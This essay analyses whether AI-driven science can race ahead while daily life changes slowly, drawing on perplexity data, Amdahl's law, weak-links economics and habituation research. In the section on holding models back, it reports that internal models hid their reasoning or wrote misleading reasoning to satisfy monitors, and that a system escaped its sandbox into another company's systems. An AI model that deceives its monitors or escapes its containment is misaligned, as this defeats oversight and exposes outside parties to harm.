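In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a "step change in performance of our internal model" helped inspire the attempt. This is hard to reconcile with gradual progress, even inside the laboratory. Altman said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that he had not expected the result so soon.

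The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on the problem. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex extensively, and had a breakthrough in August. Comparing their time with the internal model's 88 hours may overstate the gap. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster, whose account Willison quotes, says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions.

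In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) guesses from OpenAI's published figures that this model was GPT-6.2 Astra, or a model that shared the first stage of its training. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the guess is right, the public waited about two and a half months, and OpenAI was still releasing its models in fairly small steps.

It is less clear whether companies can keep releasing AI in small steps. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Many employees no longer believed this was possible. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so outsiders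 cannot check how representative they are. But there is public evidence that the stronger models exist. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

Outsiders who get a closer look at an AI company cannot always share what they see. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave the public with little evidence about how fast research is moving inside the company.

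### Whether to hold a model back

The case for holding a model back is that its makers may be unable to control it. Mills's sources said that the strongest models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Releasing such a model would give millions of people access to it, including some who are malicious. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI has to be prepared to stop or slow its work, or to withhold its strongest systems, until it can show convincingly that they are safe. In 2023, OpenAI had reserved the right to do this.

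The case against withholding AI systems from the public is largely the one OpenAI made in 2023. People who have never used a system cannot learn its weaknesses, and governments are unlikely to write good rules for abilities they have not seen. The laboratory also loses what it would have learned from users.

Keeping a model inside a company also doesn't guarantee that it stays there. During an evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI system escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Altman called this OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model can therefore harm people before they have had any chance to get used to it.

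Some people in the industry favour a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and release narrower products, for example for science and business. This would spread many of the gains and limit misuse, but it would also hide how capable the strongest models had become. Daily life could feel calm because the companies were holding those models back, and for a while the prediction of a gradual transition would look more accurate than it was.

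Iterative deployment is easiest to defend when models are weak, since mistakes do little harm and people can learn from them. As models grow more dangerous, the case for withholding them gets stronger, but society also has more need to prepare, and neither releasing models nor keeping them secret solves both problems.

### Publishing the pace

A company can also tell outsiders how fast its models are improving without releasing the models. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives a measure of the company's internal progress. He acknowledged that the measure would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this.

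Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that really comes next at each of N points, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, while a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, or a log-perplexity of 0.

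According to the summary of Pachocki's post in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

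In a December 2026 podcast interview with the investment firm a16z, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had begun sharing perplexity to give people a feel for how quickly models were getting smarter and to help them predict what would come next. He also said people at OpenAI were often wrong about what its newest internal models could do. When a host mentioned a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive that companies release each model before training it further, Altman supported the aim but was unsure of the method, and put more weight on common limits to how fast and how far AI develops.

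Perplexity is an incomplete guide to what the public will experience. Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but noted that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite coming out almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from gains that perplexity doesn't measure. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity still rose about half as fast as the capability of the best of those models overall.

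The sudden acceleration may also exaggerate the change in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no similar break. METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use longer outputs. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the accumulated progress appeared in a single model even though no one had held back a finished one.

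Even with an accurate curve, people would not know what to prepare for. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on it. A government that had seen the chart in August would have known that OpenAI had a better model, but not that the model was about to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

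## Whether science can race ahead while daily life barely changes

When OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, hardly anyone outside mathematics had to do anything differently the next day. Altman's forecast requires many more discoveries like it. He expects science to speed up enormously while most people's days stay much the same, which can happen only if something delays discoveries from reaching the public. The usual explanation is a bottleneck, a step that nobody can speed up and that limits the speed of the whole process.

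### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop. Researchers spend three of those years thinking: reading papers, choosing a target in the body, designing molecules and analysing results. They spend the other seven growing cells, dosing animals, recruiting patients and waiting to see how the patients respond. If an AI does the thinking 100 times faster, those three years shrink to about eleven days, but the drug still takes just over seven years.

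Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented it in 1967 as a limit on how much faster a computer program can run. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The denominator is the new duration as a share of the old one. The untouched work still takes 1 − s, and the accelerated work takes s/k. For the drug, s is 0.3 and k is 100, so the speed-up is 1/(0.7 + 0.003), or about 1.42. An infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 1.43. An AI that did the thinking just ten times faster would cut the total to 7.3 years, and all further progress in AI could save less than four months more.

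In a document on drug development, OpenAI gives a median of 8.3 years for testing an innovative drug in people and 12 to 15 years for the whole path from research to approval. Even if AI did everything before the first human trial in an afternoon, patients would typically still wait more than eight years. DNA sequencing has improved a billionfold and one branch of chemistry 800-fold, but the output of new treatments has not kept pace. The average clinical programme also grew longer, from about 83 months in 2008–2013 to about 90 months in 2014–2018.

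Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, not how many a laboratory can attempt. A team that thinks 100 times faster could spend the same three years examining 100 times as many molecules. No patient would get a drug any sooner, but in year ten there might be many more drugs, or much better ones, if there were enough doctors and volunteers to test them.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of automation that began with textile looms more than 200 years ago. They used the economist William Baumol's idea, as summarised by Jones (2025), that growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". As machines make some things very cheap, the slow and expensive things that people still need take up a larger share of the economy.

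Charles Jones, who teaches at Stanford, has since developed this into a theory of "weak links". The central formula, from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combines many tasks into total output:

Y = (Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i done and αᵢ is the task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes the tasks complements. Output then stays finite even if most tasks become free and unlimited, because it still depends on the rest.

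If σ is one half, both exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Other values of σ give very different ceilings. The table shows the maximum that total output could reach, as a multiple of today's, if AI did a given share of the work at no cost and everything else stayed the same.

| Share of work that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
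| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 215 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 100 | 46,000 |

These ceilings would all be higher if they accounted for workers moving from automated tasks to the remaining ones. They still show why sensible people disagree so much, because the choice of σ hardly matters when AI does 30% of the work but matters more than anything else when it does 99%. Estimates of σ between labour and capital in the United States include 0.4 to 0.5 and, for manufacturing, 0.7. Nobody knows whether these estimates apply to an economy run largely by AI.

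Jones and Tonetti tested the theory against historical data. Within a typical task, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers, so the gain from automation comes mostly from giving the task to a machine that keeps improving. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. The weakest part of this calculation is the list of which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti got that list by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

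They forecast that economic growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but will explode in about 2060 if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry. In both forecasts, growth picks up slowly for decades, and the explosion comes only after machines take over the last weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones holds this cautious view while calling AI probably "the most transformative technology of the modern era".

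This is the most respectable support for the gradualness prediction, but Altman can't use all of it. He also promises a much richer world, and the bottlenecks that would keep people's routines the same would also limit economic growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives 4% more output by 2040 as an example of what the weak-links model predicts. A gain that small could easily leave daily life much the same, but it would not pay for the new policies that Altman hopes will help people whose jobs disappear.

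### Invention, application and adoption

The "normal technology" school that OpenAI described takes its name from work by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades because a new ability has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms choose to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Narayanan's slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. The invention is the large language model, the product is a code editor with AI built in, the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps for themselves, and the last stage might be software tailored to each person. A laboratory can improve the model in months.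 Getting a hospital or a tax office to reorganise around it takes much longer, and a better model does little to speed that up.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis as a "long causal chain" from capability to impact. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to intervene and can worry less about how fast laboratories improve their models. They think this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves.

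Part of this is a recommendation. They write that many limits on AI's power are outside the AI system "and should be". A drug regulator or a rule that a doctor must sign off on a diagnosis slows adoption on purpose. Governments can remove such limits, and companies can lobby them to do so, so the limits last only as long as people want them to. The chain also describes things that people choose to adopt, so it fits a code editor better than a computer virus, whose victims don't choose it.

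### How Amodei gets a faster forecast from similar premises

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that bottlenecks limit what intelligence can do. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when other things are scarce. He wrote that an air force needs both planes and pilots, and that extra pilots don't help much once there are no more planes (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024).

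He listed five things that can hold back even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Physical experiments take time. Some questions need data that nobody has collected. Some systems, such as economies or the weather, are inherently hard to predict. People may refuse to cooperate, or the law may require their involvement. Nobody can break the laws of physics. A supporter of the normal-technology view could accept all five.

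Yet Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, according to *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024). The 5 to 10 years begin with the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

Amodei's forecast is so fast because he expects AI to do far more than analyse data. AI for Less Suffering quotes him describing it as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do". That includes inventing instruments, designing better experiments and telling people in the laboratory what to do next. In Amdahl's formula, he is mostly disputing the value of s. If AI speeds up its share of the work a hundredfold, that share has to be about 91% for biology as a whole to go ten times faster. If the share is 30%, as in the imaginary drug programme, biology goes only 1.4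 times faster however clever the AI becomes.

The formula is a little unfair to him, since he is forecasting the number of discoveries, and laboratories can work on many at once. Biologists could make ten times as many discoveries a year even if each one still spent years in trials.

### How AI might remove the bottlenecks

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the most detailed case that bottlenecks will not keep daily life changing at its familiar pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in the decade after it matches human researchers, even allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

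In their basic model, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. Even in their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold. They then allow for the physical side of research by assuming that total effort is C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. If P doesn't grow, C has to grow about 43% faster to sustain the same rate of progress. A ten-million-fold increase in thinking would still be more than enough.

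The result depends heavily on that expression, which corresponds to σ = 1. Taken literally, it implies that enough thinking could make up for almost any shortage of laboratories. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test a harsher assumption, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, that researchers eventually run out of useful things to do while they wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. Under this assumption, ten million times as much effort makes technology grow only about thirteen times as fast as it does now, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear" once new ideas also become harder to find.

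They also argue that AI systems could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations in fields such as materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body. When a real experiment was still needed, the systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought designing it. People could do more of the laboratory work under AI direction, and robots could later replace them. In July 2026, Semafor described a similar future in which humanoid robots handle mice and slice tissue in laboratories that never close. A laboratory that now runs 40 hours a week would get about four times as much done by running around the clock, but experiments that depend on mice aging would still take as long as they do now.

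MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that the world's overall progress is an average across fields. The world could make a century of progress in a decade with none in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. They give this as a reason to expect a transformed world, but it also describes how science could advance rapidly without most people noticing.

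They do not expect that to last. Once robots can do skilled manual work, factories could build the robots that build more factories, and industrial output might double every few years or even months. They wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person". They expected a fairly gradual start because people would have to help build the first good robots.

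Altman treats society's inertia as protection against rapid change, but MacAskill and Moorhouse see it as a hazard, because speeding up technology is like slowing down everything that cannot keep up with it. They ask readers to imagine the last hundred years with the same inventions but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People's habits might change very little, but their governments would make terrible mistakes.

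In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that bottlenecks will limit research and that daily life will change first. They estimate that formal research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They therefore expect companies to earn more by automating ordinary work than by automating research.

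Research is also harder to automate than it looks. Erdil and Barnett reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The others required things like handling tissue samples, running studies and coordinating with colleagues. An AI able to do all that could also do most other jobs, so they expect a gradual transition that everyone would notice, with several disruptive waves of automation before scientific progress speeds up sharply.

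### The assumption they disagree about

Everyone in this debate believes in bottlenecks, but they mainly disagree about how long some essential work will still require people or slow physical processes. Aghion, Jones and Jones allowed for explosive growth if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger at Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes the gap to automation coming sooner than Jones will consider.

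The value of σ also matters, but mostly during the long period when AI does nearly all tasks and people still do some. If machines do every task, no slow human tasks are left for them to complement.

Altman's forecast depends partly on which tasks are automated last. The work that slows laboratory science is largely manual, social or legal, such as moving samples, caring for patients, building equipment and winning approval. Ordinary jobs involve the same kinds of work. A robot that could run a biology laboratory could also stack shelves and look after the elderly. Once AI gets past the physical bottlenecks, the same machines would appear at work and at home, so the period in which science accelerates but daily life does not would probably end.

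Until then, the two can come apart a long way in fields that need no laboratory. They did in 2026.

### The cases of 2026

Mathematics is the clearest example. Prime numbers become rarer as one counts higher, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis equivalent to a very tight limit on the formula's error. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

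He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians checked the proof with several programs and announced the next day that it was valid. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

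No step in this process had to wait for tests on patients or mice, or for a regulator's approval, so in Amdahl's terms, s was close to 1. OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" in 2026 was far too modest, but its forecast that daily life would stay constant still held after the proof. Households don't use the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians had assumed for generations that it was true.

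That makes it good evidence that both halves of Altman's prediction can be true at once, but only for a field that was already remote from daily life when people did all the work. Such a field may not stay remote. Number theory had almost no practical use until cryptographers began building security systems on it in the 1970s.

A treatment found with AI can still take years to reach patients. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a treatment for progressive lung scarring. The first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, received a dose in September 2026. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is Near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the trial is meant to include 320 patients over 52 weeks. According to Insilico's announcement, the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things went well.

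Some of that delay is biological. To learn whether a drug slows the decline in patients' breathing over a year, researchers have to watch patients for a year. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* distinguishes trials that mainly help researchers learn about a disease from those that mainly confirm that a drug works. Better models might replace some of the learning, but Phase 3 trials are mostly confirmation, and their purpose is to test the prediction that a drug will work.

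Most of the remaining time goes to recruitment, paperwork and review, which governments and companies could choose to shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse recount that during the pandemic, a key American meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give the public at least 15 days' notice. If AI starts to produce many promising drugs, patients will press for faster trials, and part of the "three to four years" may prove avoidable.

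In the December 2026 interview that 凤凰网 translated, Altman expected great progress in biology and medicine but had no strong intuition about how much the need for data from the physical world would slow it down. He had heard experts give very different answers, and his own forecast for 2035 depends on which is right.

Weather forecasting sits between mathematics and medicine. AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. The center had begun using AI models only in June 2025. Adoption was quick because forecasts can be checked within days, and because the center already had forecasters, warnings and an audience, so nobody had to buy anything or learn a new habit.

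The improvement gives a family on the coast perhaps an extra day to board up the windows and leave. That is a real change to their lives, though they won't notice it in most years.

### A discovery that could reach everyone at once

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

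The remedy already exists in post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. It uses different mathematics, which these weaknesses do not affect. The US government called on organisations to switch as soon as possible, and eight large technology companies supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

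Unlike a new drug, a mathematical attack on encryption can be used without a clinical trial. Anyone with a working method can turn it into software, copy it for free and use it against people who have never used an AI product. But the defence has to go through every stage that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Companies have to write new software, customers have to install it, and someone has to find the overlooked machines that still run the old code. Switching to new encryption also cannot protect secrets that a thief has already copied.

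Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits and may speed up its dangers. When a system is only as strong as its weakest link, improving one link helps very little, but breaking one can bring down the whole system. Jones gives the hacking of the financial system as an example. Weak links are therefore an economist's best reason to expect a calm decade, but also a reason to worry about a sudden crisis.

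The episode also challenges the normal-technology thesis. Two companies abandoned multi-year plans because of what unreleased models could do. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that no harm has occurred, that an attacker would still have to deploy the method, and that society is using its chance to intervene. But that chance exists because the first people known to have found the weaknesses chose to report them. The companies warned in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

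It also suggests that slow adoption is not inevitable. If Anthropic and OpenAI meet their new deadline, they will have completed several years of migration in a few months, without new technology, because they had a good reason to hurry. Altman called encryption a somewhat special case because governments care about it so much. But people might well demand a faster rollout of a cancer drug too, even if few would push for faster use of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

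### How long discoveries stay remote

How soon a discovery reaches ordinary people depends mostly on the steps it must go through first, and only a little on how clever it is. The delays below are rough estimates and assume that robots and regulators stay much as they were in 2026.

| Kind of discovery | What stands in the way | Time before people feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Somebody has to find a use for it | Years or decades, and often never |
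| New medicines | Trials in people, then approval | About eight years from the first human trial, or three to four from the start of the last one |
| New materials, machines and energy sources | Building factories and power plants | At least the one to three years it takes to build a plant |
| Better forecasts within an existing service | Checks against real results | Months to a couple of years |
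| Attacks on digital systems | Only the attacker's willingness and any defences already in place | Possibly days |

On these figures, the late 2020s could bring astonishing science and fairly ordinary days, provided that nobody uses what the last row describes. The mid-2030s are much harder to predict, because a delay postpones a change without making it smaller. If AI increased the number of good new drugs entering human trials tenfold in 2027, and hospitals found the staff and volunteers to test them, pharmacies would look normal for about eight years. The drugs would then begin to arrive together in 2035, the year by which Altman predicted everyday life would have changed very little.

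## How people get used to new abilities

A discovery may not feel new for long after it reaches people. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman observes that people are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph, but soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. They go from being amazed that it can write a small computer program to wondering when it will create a whole company. "This is how the singularity goes," he writes, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." In business slang, "table stakes" are the minimum a product or worker must offer to compete.

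At least three processes could produce this effect. People's emotional reaction can fade, as when a neighbour's piano stops annoying them. Psychologists call this habituation. The baseline people compare things with can also move, so a translation app that seemed miraculous one year seems slow the next. Or people can change the definition of a milestone, so passing it no longer counts for much.

People whose excitement has faded may still know exactly how much has changed, but they will underestimate the change if they start comparing new abilities with a more recent baseline. Redefining a term can also have legal effects, as it could have had under the AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

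As evidence that the excitement fades, Altman says that "after some initial shock, most of us are pretty used to it". He cites no measurements, but his own reaction is consistent with this. In September 2026, in the week after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, thanked him for talking to her after "a wild week of news". He replied, "They're all wild now." The head of an AI company is not typical of the public, so opinion polls are a better guide to whether the public has calmed down. Some of the best measurements of moving baselines come from research on how people react to the weather.

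### How quickly strange weather becomes normal

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted the tweets about weather in each county and week and compared the counts with local temperatures going back to 1981, allowing for rain, humidity, cloud, the season and the number of Twitter users. Because some places had warmed or cooled more than others, they could check whether people reacted less to an unusual temperature if they had experienced it often in recent years.

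People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and time of year, but less so as they got used to it. In the coldest quarter of the data, people stopped remarking on a week 3°C colder than the 1980s average once they had lived through more than five years of such cold. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. People got used to humid heat even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

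People might have stopped talking about unusual weather because they had learned to cope with it, or because it no longer surprised them. To find out which, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, using two programs that score words as positive or negative. Unusual cold in cold weather and unusual heat in humid weather both made people gloomier. People were still gloomier after five to ten years of these conditions, long after they had stopped talking about them. The researchers call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the fable of a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it dies.

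Word scores are a crude measure of mood, and Twitter users don't represent the whole country. But if people had stopped commenting because they had learned to cope, their mood should have recovered too.

People can miss a very large change when they judge it against a moving baseline. Suppose the climate warms by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year with the one five years before. Every year will seem 0.25°C too warm, so the hundredth year will seem no stranger than the tenth, although the climate will by then be 5°C warmer than at the start. Ordinary year-to-year variation easily hides a difference of 0.25°C. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 high-emissions simulations of this century, 26% of years were cooler than people would have expected.

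The same reasoning works for exponential growth. If an ability doubles every T years and people compare it with what they knew L years ago, then the improvement they see is

x(t) / x(t − L) = 2^(L/T)

On an exponential curve, the improvement over a fixed number of years is the same whenever it is measured, so steady progress would seem equally impressive every year. This is about the best mathematical case for Altman's forecast that the singularity will feel "impressive but manageable". But the result depends heavily on the doubling time. Compared with five years earlier, people would see a 32-fold improvement if the ability doubled every year, about a 100-fold improvement if it doubled every nine months and a 1,000-fold improvement if it doubled every six. If growth speeds up, people will therefore still feel the acceleration, even though their baseline moves. A more recent baseline would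 soften the effect. Compared with two years earlier, the improvements would be 4-fold, 6-fold and 16-fold.

The weather study is only a rough guide to how people respond to AI. Cold weeks come back every winter, while many advances in AI happen only once. People also choose to use AI and often benefit from it, but they don't choose humid heatwaves. There is no good reason to think that people's baseline for AI is also two to eight years old. As with the weather, though, people can probably stop remarking on AI while it affects them as much as ever.

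### Milestones that change once AI passes them

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 computers would imitate people well enough in typed conversation that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He also expected the use of words to change so much by then that people could talk about machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

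Machines passed Alan Turing's test about 25 years later than he expected. In a 2025 experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. OpenAI recalls that passing the popular version of the test "felt impossibly out of reach", then suddenly felt close, and then was suddenly in the past.

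Turing's prediction about language has been less accurate. Many people who talk to chatbots every day still object to the idea that machines think, and have instead lowered their opinion of the Turing test.

This is partly justified. Before AI systems could hold a conversation, it was reasonable to assume that any system that could would also have most other human abilities. But chatbots conversed fluently while failing at much simpler tasks, so people learned that conversation was a weaker test than they had hoped, much as they had learned about chess in 1997.

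Dismissing an achievement as unimpressive only because AI has now managed it is harder to defend. In the December 2026 a16z interview, as 凤凰网 translated it, Altman complained that some people were already treating the year's advances in mathematics as unsurprising. He said it would be hard to find an expert in AI or mathematics who had foreseen them in January.

The definition of AGI has tended to become easier to meet, as Heath complained in 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman greeted GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also called the model AGI. Altman accepted a definition close to the one in OpenAI's charter, but told Fortune that people who get too hung up on the exact definition can "lose the magnitude of what's happening".

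He has a point, since GPT-6 Astra has the same abilities whatever anyone calls them. But a vague milestone is a poor warning, because nobody can say when it has been reached.

*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) suggests that clear thresholds make the impact of gradual change seem greater. In an experiment, the researchers told people about a town that was getting warmer. Some saw a chart of the town's temperature each year, and others saw a chart of whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated both datasets with equally strong underlying trends.

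People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. Across experiments with 799 people, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the lake chart would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the work, reports similar results with real lake data. PreventionWeb's *How clear and simple data visualizations bring climate crisis home* suggests that a rising line can look gradual or unimportant, while a lake that stops freezing is more striking.

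The result from Liu and colleagues, who did not study AI, may help explain why some advances attract more attention than others. The Riemann hypothesis is like the frozen lake, because either somebody has proved it or nobody has. AGI and OpenAI's perplexity score are more like the temperature. A list of famous problems that AI has solved would probably get more attention than a graph of falling perplexity, and Altman seems to agree. In the same interview, he said that people would feel the progress of science week by week and month by month, and he considered this more important than the scores.

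But people who notice a change more don't necessarily judge it more accurately. People who saw the lake chart also thought the temperature had risen more, even though the trends matched. A run of famous proofs could likewise make AI's progress look more sudden than it is.

### Getting used to something harmful

Getting used to things often helps people. Someone who stayed amazed by electric light would struggle to concentrate, and a public that panicked at every new AI model would make bad decisions. Altman cites people's ability to adapt as a reason to expect that the transition will be manageable, but people can also get used to things that are bad for them.

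His own examples show this. *The Gentle Singularity* describes social media feeds as misaligned AI, because their algorithms keep people scrolling by exploiting "something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference". Hundreds of millions of people are used to those feeds. According to Sanders, he said in the December interview that people looking back in 20 or 30 years "will not believe how bad we have it". He mentioned catching a cold at a party and feeling horrible for five days. According to a second translation, also on 凤凰网, he also mentioned commuting three hours a day. If he is right, people in 2026 accept a lot of avoidable misery as normal, and people in 2035 might too.

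Altman also seems to have changed his mind about the industrial revolution. In 2025 he used the job changes that followed it as an example of how quickly people assimilate new tools. In December 2026 he said many people who lived through it welcomed the new goods but found that factory shifts and mindless work made daily life feel less human. He hopes AI will feel more like the Renaissance.

The "very hard parts" of his forecast include the loss of whole classes of jobs, and there is good evidence on how well people get used to unemployment. In a 2004 study, the psychologist Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years. When people lost their jobs, their life satisfaction dropped sharply and then partly recovered. On average it did not return to its old level, even after they found work again. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly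 the next time, though they should have reacted less if they had got used to unemployment.

These people lost their jobs long before modern AI, usually while others in the same trade kept theirs. Unemployment might carry less stigma if AI replaced a whole profession, but comparable work might also be harder to find. Either way, the German results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people can adapt to almost anything, unless adapting only means that they carry on.

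### When changes arrive faster than people adapt

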